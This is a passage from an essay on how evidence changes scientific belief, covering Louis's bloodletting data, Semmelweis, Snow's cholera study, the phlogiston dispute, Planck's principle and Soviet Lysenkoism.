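Pierre Louis, a Paris physician who doubted Broussais, published a better-documented comparison in 1828 and expanded it into a book in 1835. All 77 of his pneumonia patients were bled at some point, so he had no unbled group. He compared the 41 first bled in the first four days of illness with the 36 first bled on days five to nine. This in effect tested the excuse that patients died because they were bled too late. If that were true, the early group should have had fewer deaths. Instead, 44% of the early group died, against 25% of the late group, a result Louis called "startling and apparently absurd".

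The groups Louis compared differed in more than when they were bled. More of the patients bled on the first day were over fifty, and anyone first bled on day seven had already survived six days of pneumonia. Louis looked for a difference in the severity of symptoms and found none. In a modern test of his data, the difference in deaths falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Early bleeding also seemed to shorten the illness by about three days. *P. C. A. Louis and the birth of clinical epidemiology* (1996) agrees that early bleeding may have shortened the illness in survivors and raised the number of deaths. The same pattern would appear if bleeding killed the patients who would have recovered slowly.

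Louis concluded only that bleeding had narrow uses, and he still recommended it in severe cases. Critics objected that no two patients are alike, so doctors cannot count them together. Louis replied that these differences made counting necessary, because nobody can judge a single case exactly, but errors of the same kind in two groups tend to cancel out. He was too optimistic, because such errors cancel reliably only when chance decides which group each patient joins. It is hard to tell how much his figures changed practice, since Broussais was already losing support when the book appeared.

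### Clean hands and clean water

Noise can't explain what happened in Vienna. The city's General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternate days. Between 1841 and 1846, about 10% of mothers died in the clinic that trained medical students, mostly of childbed fever, and about 4% in the clinic that trained midwives. By the formula above, a trial needs about 280 women in each group to detect a gap that large, and each clinic delivered nearly that many babies every month. The women knew about the difference, and some begged not to go to the students' clinic.

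Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the first clinic, saw that bad air could not explain its higher death rate, because the adjacent clinics had the same weather. In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the dead mothers'. Unlike the midwives, doctors and students went straight from autopsies to the delivery ward. In May Semmelweis made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among mothers in the first clinic fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. In 1848 it was 1.3%, about the same as in the midwives' clinic.

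Some colleagues supported Semmelweis, but the hospital let his appointment lapse in 1849. He published no full account until 1861 and then called his opponents murderers, which made him easier to ignore. He also insisted that decaying animal matter caused every case of childbed fever, which other doctors had grounds to doubt. His claim was also painful, because a doctor who accepted it had to accept that he had killed patients with his own hands. Gustav Michaelis, an obstetrician in Kiel, accepted it and took his own life in 1848.

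John Snow, a London doctor, argued from 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the excretions of other patients. He had an unusually good chance to test this in the epidemic of 1854, because two water companies had laid pipes down the same streets in parts of south London, so neighbours who breathed the same air could be drinking different water. The Lambeth company had moved its intake up the Thames in 1852, above the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still drew water from the dirty stretch. Snow went from door to door to find out which company supplied the houses where people had died. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, he counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth.

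In 1855 a scientific committee of the government's Board of Health considered Snow's theory about another outbreak, around a pump in Broad Street, and saw no reason to accept it. Snow could not identify the poison in the water. The Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini had described the cholera bacterium in 1854, but hardly anyone took notice. Miasma theory could also explain the result, because dirty water contains rotting matter and might be one more source of the poison. Farr changed his mind only during the epidemic of 1866, eight years after Snow's death, when he and others traced most of the deaths in east London to one company's unfiltered water.

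### Sewers built for the wrong reason

Belief in miasma did a great deal of good. Edwin Chadwick, the British reformer, thought that smells caused disease, so he led a campaign for drains, clean streets and piped water to get rid of them. In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames stank so badly that Parliament quickly paid for a vast system of sewers, which carried London's waste to the east of the city. London's last big cholera epidemic, in 1866, was worst in a part of the East End where the new system was not yet working.

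Sewers remove smells and bacteria together, so people who built them to get rid of the smell saw death rates fall and had good reason to believe miasma theory was right. But the theory also led Chadwick and his colleagues to have London's cesspools flushed into the Thames in the late 1840s, which made the streets smell better and fouled the water that many Londoners drank.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in Germany. Max von Pettenkofer, the leading German authority on hygiene, helped bring Munich sewers and clean water. He accepted that cholera had a germ, but thought it became dangerous only after ripening in damp soil, so drinking water could not spread it directly. In October 1892, aged 73, he drank a broth of live cholera bacteria and had only diarrhoea. He took this as support for his view, although many infected people never become seriously ill. That year cholera killed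 about 8,600 people in Hamburg, where the authorities had long shared his doubts about water and still supplied the city with unfiltered water from the Elbe. The neighbouring town of Altona took its water from the same river, below Hamburg's sewers, but filtered it through sand. Altona had far fewer deaths, and on streets along the border the cholera largely stayed on the Hamburg side.

### Counting, controls and germs

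The evidence from Hamburg convinced many people whom Snow had not, partly because they could now identify what the sand filters were removing. The German physician Robert Koch had identified the cholera bacterium in 1884, so researchers could look for it in a water sample before anyone fell ill instead of working out the cause from thousands of deaths. Germ theory also gave doctors an alternative to the old explanations. Warner argues that the theory behind bloodletting had survived in Edinburgh partly because it had no strong rival.

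England had already begun to register deaths nationally in 1837, and Farr sorted them by cause and place. A register includes people who died and so can't report how their treatment went, which removes the bias that de Barra and colleagues describe. But it does not show why they died, as Farr's own formula for cholera illustrates. Finding out why requires comparing groups that differ in only one respect, as the customers of the two water companies very nearly did.

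Doctors were slow to apply this to their own treatments. Thomas (1969) argues in *Experiment versus Authority* that for most therapies only random assignment can separate the effect of the treatment from the choice of patients. Van Helmont had proposed assigning patients by lot some 300 years before 1948, when the British Medical Research Council published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin for tuberculosis. The researchers used random numbers to decide who received the drug. After six months, 4 of the 55 treated patients had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who did not receive it.

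## Do scientists change their minds because of evidence or because of social pressure?

William Farr became convinced by death counts that cholera spreads through water, but Max von Pettenkofer saw similar evidence and was not convinced. A historian could explain the difference by what each man had observed, or by his reputation, his allies and his age. Since the 1960s, philosophers and sociologists have argued about whether evidence or social factors better explain why scientists change their minds.

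### Kuhn, Bloor and Collins

The American historian Thomas Kuhn started the argument with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He wrote that scientists in a settled field share a paradigm, a set of model results and standards from which they learn what counts as a problem or a solution. They put aside results that don't fit. When too many accumulate, some scientists start working within a rival paradigm, and the two camps only partly understand each other because they disagree about what a theory has to explain. Kuhn compared changing sides to a religious conversion and argued that logic alone cannot force it.

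Critics accused Thomas Kuhn of reducing science to mob psychology. That was unfair, since he also wrote that arguments can persuade most scientists in one way or another. In a 1973 lecture, he listed five things that scientists want from a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and new results. Two chemists can want all five and still choose different theories, because one cares more about accuracy and the other about scope.

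In the 1970s, a group in Edinburgh went further with what they called the strong programme. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), David Bloor asked sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. A historian breaks this rule by attributing Blondlot's belief in N-rays to national pride but Wood's disbelief simply to the facts. Bloor and his colleague Barry Barnes claimed that the truth of a belief never explains by itself why somebody holds it, and that training, trust and interests always play a part. They did not claim that all beliefs are equally true, and Bloor accepted that experience is also a cause of belief.

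The British sociologist Harry Collins argued that experiments alone cannot always settle a scientific dispute. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, but Weber could reply that their detectors were not good enough. Physicists could not tell whether a detector was good without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they needed a good detector to know that. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress, and argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that physicists escaped it through reputation and persuasion. He contrasted it with building a laser, where the problem does not arise because everyone agrees that a working laser burns things.

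The regress is real, but Weber's critics had better ways to escape it than Collins allowed. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin pointed out in 1994 that the critics had fed pulses of known energy into their detectors to check that the detectors responded. Weber had also reported signals that matched between his own recordings and another laboratory's, but the two recordings turned out to have been made more than four hours apart. The gravitational waves that physicists first detected in 2015 were far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered. The physicists who dismissed his claim by 1975 were right, whatever part rhetoric played in persuading them.

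### What evidence can rule out

A scientist can always save a theory from a bad result by changing some other assumption. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and the strong programme relied heavily on it to argue that if evidence never dictates a theory, something else must settle the choice. The American philosopher Larry Laudan replied in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that this does not follow, because keeping a theory can be unreasonable even when it involves no contradiction. If experiments count heavily against three of five theories, they are enough to explain why those three lost, without any appeal to patronage. A sociologist may still be able to explain why one of the other two won.

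Laudan had earlier proposed that sociologists should explain only the beliefs that scientists held for bad reasons. Bloor's opposing view is stronger, because even a good reason persuades only people who have the training to follow it and who trust the person reporting the data. For example, the British geophysicist Keith Runcorn came to accept continental drift because his own group's magnetic measurements made little sense without it. But according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, most geologists did not know the methods well enough to appreciate the result, and the specialists' disagreements gave them a reason to wait.

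Philip Kitcher tried to combine the two sides in *The Advancement of Science* (1993). He accepted that scientists want credit, defer to authority and protect their friends, but argued that they can still converge on better theories because experiments keep ruling out ways to defend the worse one. Its defenders avoid one objection only to meet another, and the theory becomes less useful each time. One of his main examples was phlogiston, which Kuhn and Bloor had also used.

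### What Lavoisier's balance showed

In the early eighteenth century the German physician Georg Ernst Stahl taught that a metal is a compound of phlogiston and a powder called calx. According to his theory, heating the metal in air drives off the phlogiston and leaves the calx, and heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, turns it back into metal. The theory also held that a candle goes out under a jar because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston.

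But the calx weighs more than the metal, and it should weigh less if heating takes something away. In 1772 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier found that sulphur and phosphorus also gain weight when they burn. Two years later he heated tin in a sealed vessel. The total weight did not change until he broke the seal and air rushed in, so the tin had taken its extra weight from the air inside.

Lavoisier's best-known demonstration used mercury, which he heated in a closed volume of air for twelve days. Red calx formed on the surface and about a sixth of the air disappeared. He collected 45 grains of the calx (a grain is about 0.05 grams) and heated it more strongly. This produced 41.5 grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. He later named the gas oxygen. It weighs about half a grain per cubic inch, which accounts for the missing 3.5 grains.

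These weighings showed that burning substances take up part of the air, but not that nothing leaves them at the same time. A chemist could say that a metal loses phlogiston as it gains air, and because phlogiston was supposed to weigh almost nothing, weighing the metal could not prove him wrong. Henry Cavendish, perhaps the most careful experimenter in Britain, wrote in 1784 that phlogiston explained the facts about as well as Lavoisier's theory, and he continued to accept phlogiston.

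Phlogiston could even explain why metals dissolving in acid give off an inflammable gas, now called hydrogen. Its supporters could say that the gas was phlogiston leaving the metal, and Lavoisier had no good answer until 1783, when he learned that Cavendish had made water by burning the gas. He concluded that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and that the gas comes from the water in the acid, not from the metal. In 1785 he and Jean-Baptiste Meusnier split water by passing steam through a red-hot iron tube, then made water again from the two gases.

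Bloor's favourite case was an experiment in which the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated red lead, a calx of lead, in a jar of inflammable gas standing over water. The gas disappeared and the powder turned into lead, so Priestley thought the calx had absorbed phlogiston. In Lavoisier's version, the gas was hydrogen, which had taken oxygen out of the powder and made water. Nobody noticed this water because the jar already stood in water. Both men could explain everything they saw, but only Lavoisier's version predicted that new water would appear if the jar stood over mercury instead. Water did appear, and Priestley had to add that the gas had contained it all along. This is the sort of escape Kitcher had in mind, since it saves the theory but makes it harder to test.

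### Who gave up phlogiston

In 1785 Lavoisier wrote that people who have long seen nature in one way find it hard to adopt new ideas. He expected older readers to resist his theory and put his hopes in younger ones. The well-known converts to his theory do not fit this prediction very well.

| Chemist | Born | Gave up phlogiston | Age at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Louis Berthollet, Paris | 1748 | 1785 | 36 |
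| Antoine-François Fourcroy, Paris | 1755 | about 1786 | about 31 |
| Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, Dijon | 1737 | 1787 | 50 |
| Joseph Black, Edinburgh | 1728 | by 1790 | 62 |
| Richard Kirwan, London and Dublin | 1733 | 1791 | 57 |
| Martin Heinrich Klaproth, Berlin | 1743 | 1792 | 48 |
| Joseph Priestley, Birmingham, later Pennsylvania | 1733 | never | died at 70 |

These seven famous chemists are not a representative sample. Still, Kirwan gave up phlogiston and Priestley never did, although they were born in the same year and Kirwan had written the leading defence of the theory. Most of these chemists were already well established when they changed sides, within about seven years of the experiments on water.

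Lavoisier and his allies did a great deal to speed up acceptance of his oxygen theory. In 1787 he, Berthollet, Fourcroy and Guyton published a new system of chemical names based on it. A calx became an oxide, so students who learned the name also learned that the powder contains oxygen. Marie-Anne Paulze Lavoisier, his wife and collaborator, translated Kirwan's defence of phlogiston into French in 1788, and the group printed it with a rebuttal after each part. The editor of the main French physics journal was hostile, so they founded their own, the *Annales de chimie*, in 1789. Lavoisier published his textbook the same year.

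Money also affected who could check Lavoisier's results. He was a rich tax collector, and few chemists could afford instruments like his. Priestley complained about their cost and complexity, and the English writer William Nicholson objected that Lavoisier printed more decimal places than his measurements could support. These complaints were fair, and they resemble the problem Collins described, since readers had to trust results they could not repeat. But chemists could repeat the mercury experiment cheaply. In Germany, where pride in Stahl slowed acceptance of the new theory, the dispute centered on whether pure red calx of mercury gives off oxygen when heated. Klaproth and others in Berlin tried it in 1792, found that it does, and accepted the new theory.

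### Do older scientists hold out?

The physicist Max Planck made Lavoisier's worry famous when he wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. This idea is now called Planck's principle. Planck had in mind a dispute over the theory of heat, in which the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald was one of his main opponents.

Neither man fits the principle well. Ostwald had long denied that atoms exist, but he publicly accepted them at 55, after new experiments. In 1900, at 42, Planck suddenly dropped his career-long conviction that statistics has no fundamental place in physics, according to *Planck, Photon Statistics, and Bose-Einstein Condensation* (2007). He also let Einstein publish a paper on light, though he strongly disagreed with it.

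Planck's principle contains two claims, that older scientists resist new theories more and that fields change by replacing people. The second can be true without the first. If a fraction *q* of a field's original members have left after some years, and the field has grown by a factor *G*, the newcomers' share of the field is

$$s = 1 - \frac{1-q}{G}.$$

If a quarter of a field's members leave and the field stays the same size, newcomers make up 25% of it. If the field doubles in size over the same period, they make up 62.5%. The average opinion in a fast-growing field can therefore change a good deal even if no one changes their mind and hardly anyone dies.

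David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the first claim in 1978 on British scientists' response to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to Fischer's *Max Planck on innovation and age*, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether the scientists accepted the evolution of species, so Fischer's statement that it had no influence is a little too strong. In 1980 Diamond found a similarly weak effect among economic historians deciding whether to accept statistical methods.

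Contrary to Planck's principle, Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Bao, Lu and Li suggest in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) that the older geologists had broader experience, or risked less by changing their minds late in their careers. The second explanation is a social one. Xavier Le Pichon, a French geophysicist who took part in the change, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that his colleagues adopted the theory because it fitted so many measurements, and set aside several major observations that seemed to contradict it. This matches Kuhn's account of how scientists behave, but the geologists were also weighing evidence.

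Newer research uses millions of papers instead of a few dozen careers. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Haochuan Cui and colleagues studied 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020. They counted a paper as disruptive when later papers cited it without citing the work it built on. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that scientists produce less disruptive work as their careers go on, though they combine existing ideas in more unusual ways. Changes in retirement law offer a partial test of cause and effect. American universities could no longer force professors to retire at 70 after 1994, while British universities could still force them to retire at 65 until 2011. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* reports that American scholars then began to cite older papers relative to British scholars.

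Older scientists lag a bit behind new research, but they replace most of what they cite. The average age of a scientist's references rises by about one month for each year of career, whereas it would rise by twelve months if the scientist never read anything new. James Evans, one of the researchers, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas", which seems too strong given his own data. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the work, also found that older scientists criticise younger colleagues' papers more often. However, the program that classified those citations counted any that merely compared or contrasted two results as criticism.

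Career patterns also differ widely between people. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and found that those who kept moving into new fields were about as likely to write highly disruptive papers late in their careers as narrow specialists were early in theirs. Wang Fang's *Senior scientists' disruptive results "last longer"* (2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, describes a study in which the chance of writing a disruptive paper that later work did not displace rose from about 1% early in a career to 2.2% after 40 years. The article quotes an outside researcher who warns that a paper's survival in citation networks is not the same as the survival of its ideas. The same warning applies to all these studies, since none of them measures whether a scientist accepted a true theory once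 the evidence was available.

A scientist's past success may matter more than age in how readily they adopt new ideas. Bao and colleagues studied more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers around 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition program, made neural networks the field's leading method. Researchers who were already successful or belonged to established teams adopted the new methods more slowly. They kept publishing a lot, but those who stuck closest to their earlier work had less impact. Lower-ranking researchers could get ahead without waiting for higher-ranking ones to die, because the old expertise had lost much of its value.

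### What happens when a star dies

The most careful test of how leading scientists affect their fields comes from economics. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015; final version 2019) started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

They first had to define each star's fields. They took the papers that the star had led in the last five years of life, and used the matching algorithm of PubMed, the US index of medical research, to find other papers with similar titles, abstracts and keywords. Each of the 3,076 sets of related papers counted as a small field. They didn't use co-authorship or citations to define the fields because the star could have influenced both.

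A field might grow or shrink for reasons unconnected with the death, so they needed a comparison group. For each dead star's paper they looked for papers from the same journal and year with a similar number of authors and citations, led by a living star within five years of the same age. This gave them 31,142 comparison fields, each with an imaginary death date copied from its match. Suppose outsiders, meaning scientists who had never written with the star, published *A*₀ papers a year in a dead star's field before the death and *A*₁ afterwards, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ in the comparison fields. In simplified form, the effect of the death is

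$$\frac{A_1/A_0}{B_1/B_0} - 1.$$

The full calculation also adjusts for the calendar year and the age of the field. Relative to comparison fields, outsiders' output rose by 8.6% after the star's death, while former collaborators' output fell by 20.7%. Small fields tend to fade after a few years, so outsiders may still have published fewer papers than before. If their output in a comparison field fell from 100 papers to 80, it would fall to about 87 in the dead star's field. The two kinds of field had followed similar paths before the deaths, and outsiders' relative output also rose when the star had died suddenly, so a decline already under way is unlikely to explain the effect.

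The extra papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most came from people who had hardly worked in the field before. The papers drew on newer literature, and most did not cite the star. The stars had rarely blocked anyone directly. In the last five years of their lives, only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because competing with a dominant figure looked unlikely to succeed. The effect was concentrated in the fields of the most eminent stars. It looked weaker where the star's collaborators formed a close group or sat on funding panels, though those differences were less certain.

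This study shows that leading scientists can keep others out of a field, but not that they were keeping false theories alive, though people often cite it as proof that Planck was right. Azoulay and colleagues say that the newcomers' results need not contradict what the field believed, and a measure of disruption suggested that they mostly didn't. A newcomer might, for instance, study the same disease with a different technique and find nothing that the dead scientist would have disputed. The newcomers also wrote less in the fields they had come from, so they did not publish more overall. The effect was small when the star had died at an advanced age, which fits poorly with the idea that science advances when old scientists die.

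### Speed and direction

Social forces clearly affect how fast scientists accept a theory. Lavoisier's journal and textbook sped up acceptance of the new chemistry, and German pride in Stahl slowed it down. Social forces also affect which questions scientists work on, as the studies of fields whose star scientists died show, and this can change a field's discoveries for years.

Social pressures have less influence over which answer scientists reach, at least when someone can test it. By the late 1790s most chemists in France, Britain and Germany had given up phlogiston, although they had different patrons, religions and national loyalties. If those differences had decided the matter, chemists in the three countries should have reached different answers. The argument isn't conclusive, because the chemists read one another's books and could have copied one another's mistakes.

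The fate of the winners' own mistakes is stronger evidence. Lavoisier believed that every acid contains oxygen, so he gave the element a name that means "acid-former". Students all over Europe learned the theory from his textbook. In 1810 the English chemist Humphry Davy argued that hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen, and chemists gradually gave up the theory, though they kept the name. Lavoisier had also listed caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, as an element, and that idea lasted another sixty years before physicists dropped it. Control of the journals and the language did not save either idea.

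Where no good test exists, prestige and habit can keep a false answer accepted for a long time, as they did with the belief that continents don't move. It also matters that the losing side can still speak. In his last defence of phlogiston, printed in Pennsylvania in 1800, Priestley pressed an objection that Lavoisier's followers could not answer. Heating iron oxide with charcoal gave an inflammable gas, though on their theory there was no water present for hydrogen to come from. Kuhn wrote that a historian will not find a point at which Priestley's resistance became unscientific, and this objection did expose a real gap in their account. In 1801 the British chemist William Cruickshank took up the problem and showed that the gas was not hydrogen but a compound of carbon and oxygen, now called carbon monoxide.

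## Can a government keep a false science in force?

The Soviet state backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes exist, for about thirty years. For much of that time it dismissed, imprisoned or killed people who disagreed with him. Soviet geneticists could not keep publishing their objections the way Joseph Priestley could keep publishing his objections to the new chemistry for as long as he lived.

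### What Lysenko promised

Winter wheat needs weeks of cold before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn and risk losing it to frost. In the late 1920s Lysenko soaked and chilled the seeds and sowed them in spring, a treatment he called vernalisation. Wheat treated this way does flower after spring sowing. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) points out that American, Russian and German researchers had studied the effect long before him without finding that it raised yields.

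Lysenko claimed that it did, and that the treated plants passed the change on to their descendants. Later he taught that breeders could "retrain" any plant by changing its surroundings, that grafting could produce hybrids, that one species could suddenly give rise to another, and that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. He named all this Michurinism, after a popular Russian fruit breeder who had recently died and whose main ideas had nothing in common with it.

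Geneticists already had good evidence against Lysenko's claim that chilling a seed could free its descendants from needing cold. Gregor Mendel's pea crosses had shown in 1865 that traits reappear in later generations in regular proportions. August Weismann had cut the tails off several generations of mice, and their young still grew normal tails. In the 1910s, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York traced the inheritance of traits in fruit flies to particular places on the chromosomes.

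Lysenko also rejected statistics. In 1939 one of his students published results from pea crosses that seemed to refute Mendel, because many families of plants differed from the expected ratio of three to one. A year later the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov showed that they differed about as much as chance would predict. In a family of 20 plants, Mendel's law predicts an average of 15 with the dominant trait, but about one family in five should have fewer than 13 or more than 17. Lysenko replied that mathematics had no bearing on biology.

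Lysenko's promises suited a government in trouble. From the late 1920s Stalin forced peasants into collective farms, and about 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–1933. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed a new variety, while Lysenko offered to do it in two or three. He was also a peasant's son at a time when the Communist Party wanted to replace the old educated class. The cytologist Vladimir Aleksandrov, in his memoir *Difficult Years of Soviet Biology* (1993), compares the authorities to a gravely ill patient who will trust any quack. Even Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, supported Lysenko's early work.

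### From Vavilov's arrest to the ban

In November 1929, several leading specialists called vernalisation promising and advised thorough tests before anyone used it widely. The government ordered farms to adopt it in 1931 without waiting for the tests.

Lysenko relied on questionnaires in place of controlled trials. Collective farms sowed some vernalised seed and filled in a form about the harvest, often without a comparable field of ordinary seed beside it. Memorial University's *TD Lysenko (1898–1976)* puts his claimed gain for wheat at up to 15%. Forms like these could produce that number from nothing. Suppose vernalisation has no effect, and the yields of two fields differ by chance by an amount *D* that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If only the farms that saw a gain report it, the average reported gain is

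$$E[D \mid D > 0] = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma.$$

With a standard deviation of 19%, which is not extreme for fields with different soils and drainage, the average report shows a gain of 15%. The plant breeder Petr Konstantinov instead used five years of data from official test plots, and in 1936 he and two colleagues reported almost no average difference.

By then Lysenko was treating criticism as sabotage. He told a congress of collective farmers in February 1935 that a class enemy is always an enemy, whether or not he is a scientist, and Stalin called out "Bravo". Vavilov lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences that year, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. Between those two dates, the state executed 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. Vavilov and Lysenko could still argue in public in October 1939, at a Moscow conference where 53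 scientists presented their positions, according to *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (1940). But Lysenko and his adviser Isai Prezent had already complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. The secret police arrested Vavilov in August 1940, and he starved to death in a prison in Saratov in early 1943. At least ten other leading researchers from his plant institute in Leningrad were shot or died in prison.

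Some geneticists kept their university posts, and after the war their position seemed to be improving. Yuri Zhdanov, a young party official responsible for science, criticised Lysenko in April 1948. He then had to write a letter of repentance, which *Lysenkoism in Biology*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes. Stalin had privately promised Lysenko his support in October 1947, and he personally edited Lysenko's speech for the academy's summer session. According to Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*, Lysenko was in the Kremlin on the night of 27 July, seeking final approval of the text.

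The session opened four days later before about 700 people. Of the 56 speakers who responded to Lysenko, eight defended genetics. In his closing speech, Lysenko revealed that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which made disagreement an offence against the party. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. Only Joseph Rapoport, who studied how chemicals cause mutations, refused, and he spent nearly ten years out of science.

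In autumn 1948 alone, universities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. In all, several thousand people lost their jobs or rank, and officials had textbooks and laboratory stocks destroyed. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist and the president of the Academy of Sciences, endorsed Lysenko in public but wrote in his diary: "Everything is so sad and shameful." This compromise let him run the academy's purge himself, and the academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

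### Why the harvests did not settle it

Crop failures hurt the farmers and the people who had less bread to eat, but neither group could remove Lysenko. The officials who could remove him had ordered farms to use his methods, so an honest report of failure would also implicate them. A farm chairman who sent such a report risked being charged with sabotage. Lysenko falsified results, according to Soyfer (2001), and Communist leaders continued to think highly of his work.

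He also moved on to new methods before anyone could finish checking the old ones. When vernalisation proved laborious and sometimes harmed germination, he turned to planting potatoes in summer, then to sowing winter wheat in Siberian stubble, and then to a branching wheat. He said it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. He knew that earlier attempts to farm branching wheat had failed.

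Good harvests also helped Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko, one of Vavilov's students, used genetics to breed a productive, rust-resistant wheat, but he told the 1948 session that his work rested on Michurinism. That was a sensible way to keep working, though it gave Lysenko's theory the credit for a crop that refuted it. Anyone who judged the theory by the best Soviet wheat would have thought it worked.

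Lysenko was responsible for only some of the failures of Soviet farming. Borinskaya and colleagues attribute the mass hunger of the early 1930s to collectivisation, the seizure of grain, drought and crop failure. Vernalised seed then covered only a small part of the country's fields, which supports their account. They make a smaller criticism of vernalisation itself, that it took too much labour and lowered germination. The suppression of genetics probably also deprived the country of better crop varieties, though nobody can measure the lost harvests precisely. The poor state of farming also protected Lysenko, because collectivisation kept yields so low that the effects of a few more failed techniques were hard to see. Stalin also needed somebody to promise an improvement after another famine killed about 2 million people in 1946–1947.

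Stalin eventually heard of the failures. In 1952 he let a botanical journal print an attack on Lysenko's theory of species, but he died the following March, and Lysenko won over his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises.

### The letter of the three hundred

In October 1955 Aleksandrov and two other biologists sent the party leadership a long memorandum against Lysenko. The memorandum and its supporting letters gathered more than 300 signatures, including those of the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm and of leading figures in the nuclear and space programmes. Khrushchev reportedly called it outrageous, but Lysenko had to give up the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956. He remained Khrushchev's adviser, however, and got the post back for a time in 1961.

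The Academy of Sciences was the one place where scientists could vote in secret. In June 1964 Khrushchev's government wanted it to elect Nikolai Nuzhdin, a close ally of Lysenko. The physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against Nuzhdin, and the members rejected him by a large majority. Khrushchev was furious, but the party removed him from power that October for other reasons. Newspapers soon printed articles against Lysenko, as Shalimov describes, and in early 1965 Lysenko lost control of the Institute of Genetics, which he had run since Vavilov's arrest.

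The Academy then sent a commission to examine the records of Lysenko's farm near Moscow. Official backing had kept his theory in the textbooks for years. At the farm, he had crossed dairy cows with Jersey bulls, a breed whose milk is rich in fat, and claimed that with the right feeding the descendants would keep giving rich milk however little Jersey ancestry they had. The commission found that the fat content fell in later generations, as expected from ordinary genetics, and that the farm's good figures owed much to extra feed and fertiliser and to getting rid of poor cows.

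The correction took about 29 years, counting from Konstantinov's 1936 figures. Few of Lysenko's allies seem to have been persuaded. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, headed the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

### Where the state pushed less hard

Lysenko's doctrine spread to other Communist countries after 1948, but some governments enforced it much harder than others. The table relies mainly on Borinskaya and colleagues.

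| Country | What the state did | When the doctrine lost ground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Arrests, mass dismissals, ban on genetics | 1964–1965 |
| Romania | Official promotion | mid-1960s |
| Czechoslovakia | Official promotion | late 1950s |
| Poland | Introduction by administrative order | after 1956 |
| China | Monopoly from 1952 | 1956 |
| Hungary | Official promotion | from 1953 |
| East Germany | Little support | never took hold |
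| Japan | Nothing | about 1950 to the mid-1950s |

Lysenko's doctrine lasted longest in the Soviet Union, which punished its critics most harshly, and barely took hold in East Germany. Hans Stubbe, who ran the main East German genetics institute, repeated the grafting experiments, found no inherited change, and kept his job. The comparison is imperfect because Eastern European governments followed Moscow's lead, and several relaxed their controls soon after Stalin's death or after Khrushchev denounced him in 1956. Their scientists may have had the evidence all along and waited until it was safe to use it.

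In China, a single political decision reopened the debate over genetics. *Michurinist Biology in the People's Republic of China, 1948-1956* (Schneider, 2012) describes how the agriculture ministry spread Michurinist biology through translations and visiting Soviet speakers. When the botanist Hu Xiansu criticised Lysenko in a 1955 textbook, the publisher's unsold copies were destroyed. A year later, Mao Zedong prompted a conference at Qingdao, where geneticists and Michurinists debated as equals. *The Qingdao Conference of 1956 on Genetics* (Li Peishan et al., 1996) calls it a turning point for Chinese biology.

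Geneticists in China could work with Mao's permission, but he could withdraw it. They soon faced persecution again, along with other scientists. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to transform the economy, officials ordered farmers to plant seedlings far too close together. This practice was based partly on Lysenko's belief that plants of the same species do not compete. A terrible famine followed, though historians mostly blame the seizure of grain and the forced communes for it.

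Genetics continued without interruption in Western Europe and the United States, where Lysenko's few scientific supporters had to compete for an audience. In Japan, many scientists took him seriously without any pressure from the state. His claims about crops helped him there, as did resentment of the American occupation. According to Iida (2015), Japanese geneticists were sympathetic at first but turned sharply critical around 1950, partly because the political setting had changed. Freedom to argue let them change their position within a few years, although politics still influenced the debate.

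### Did foreign science bring Lysenko down?

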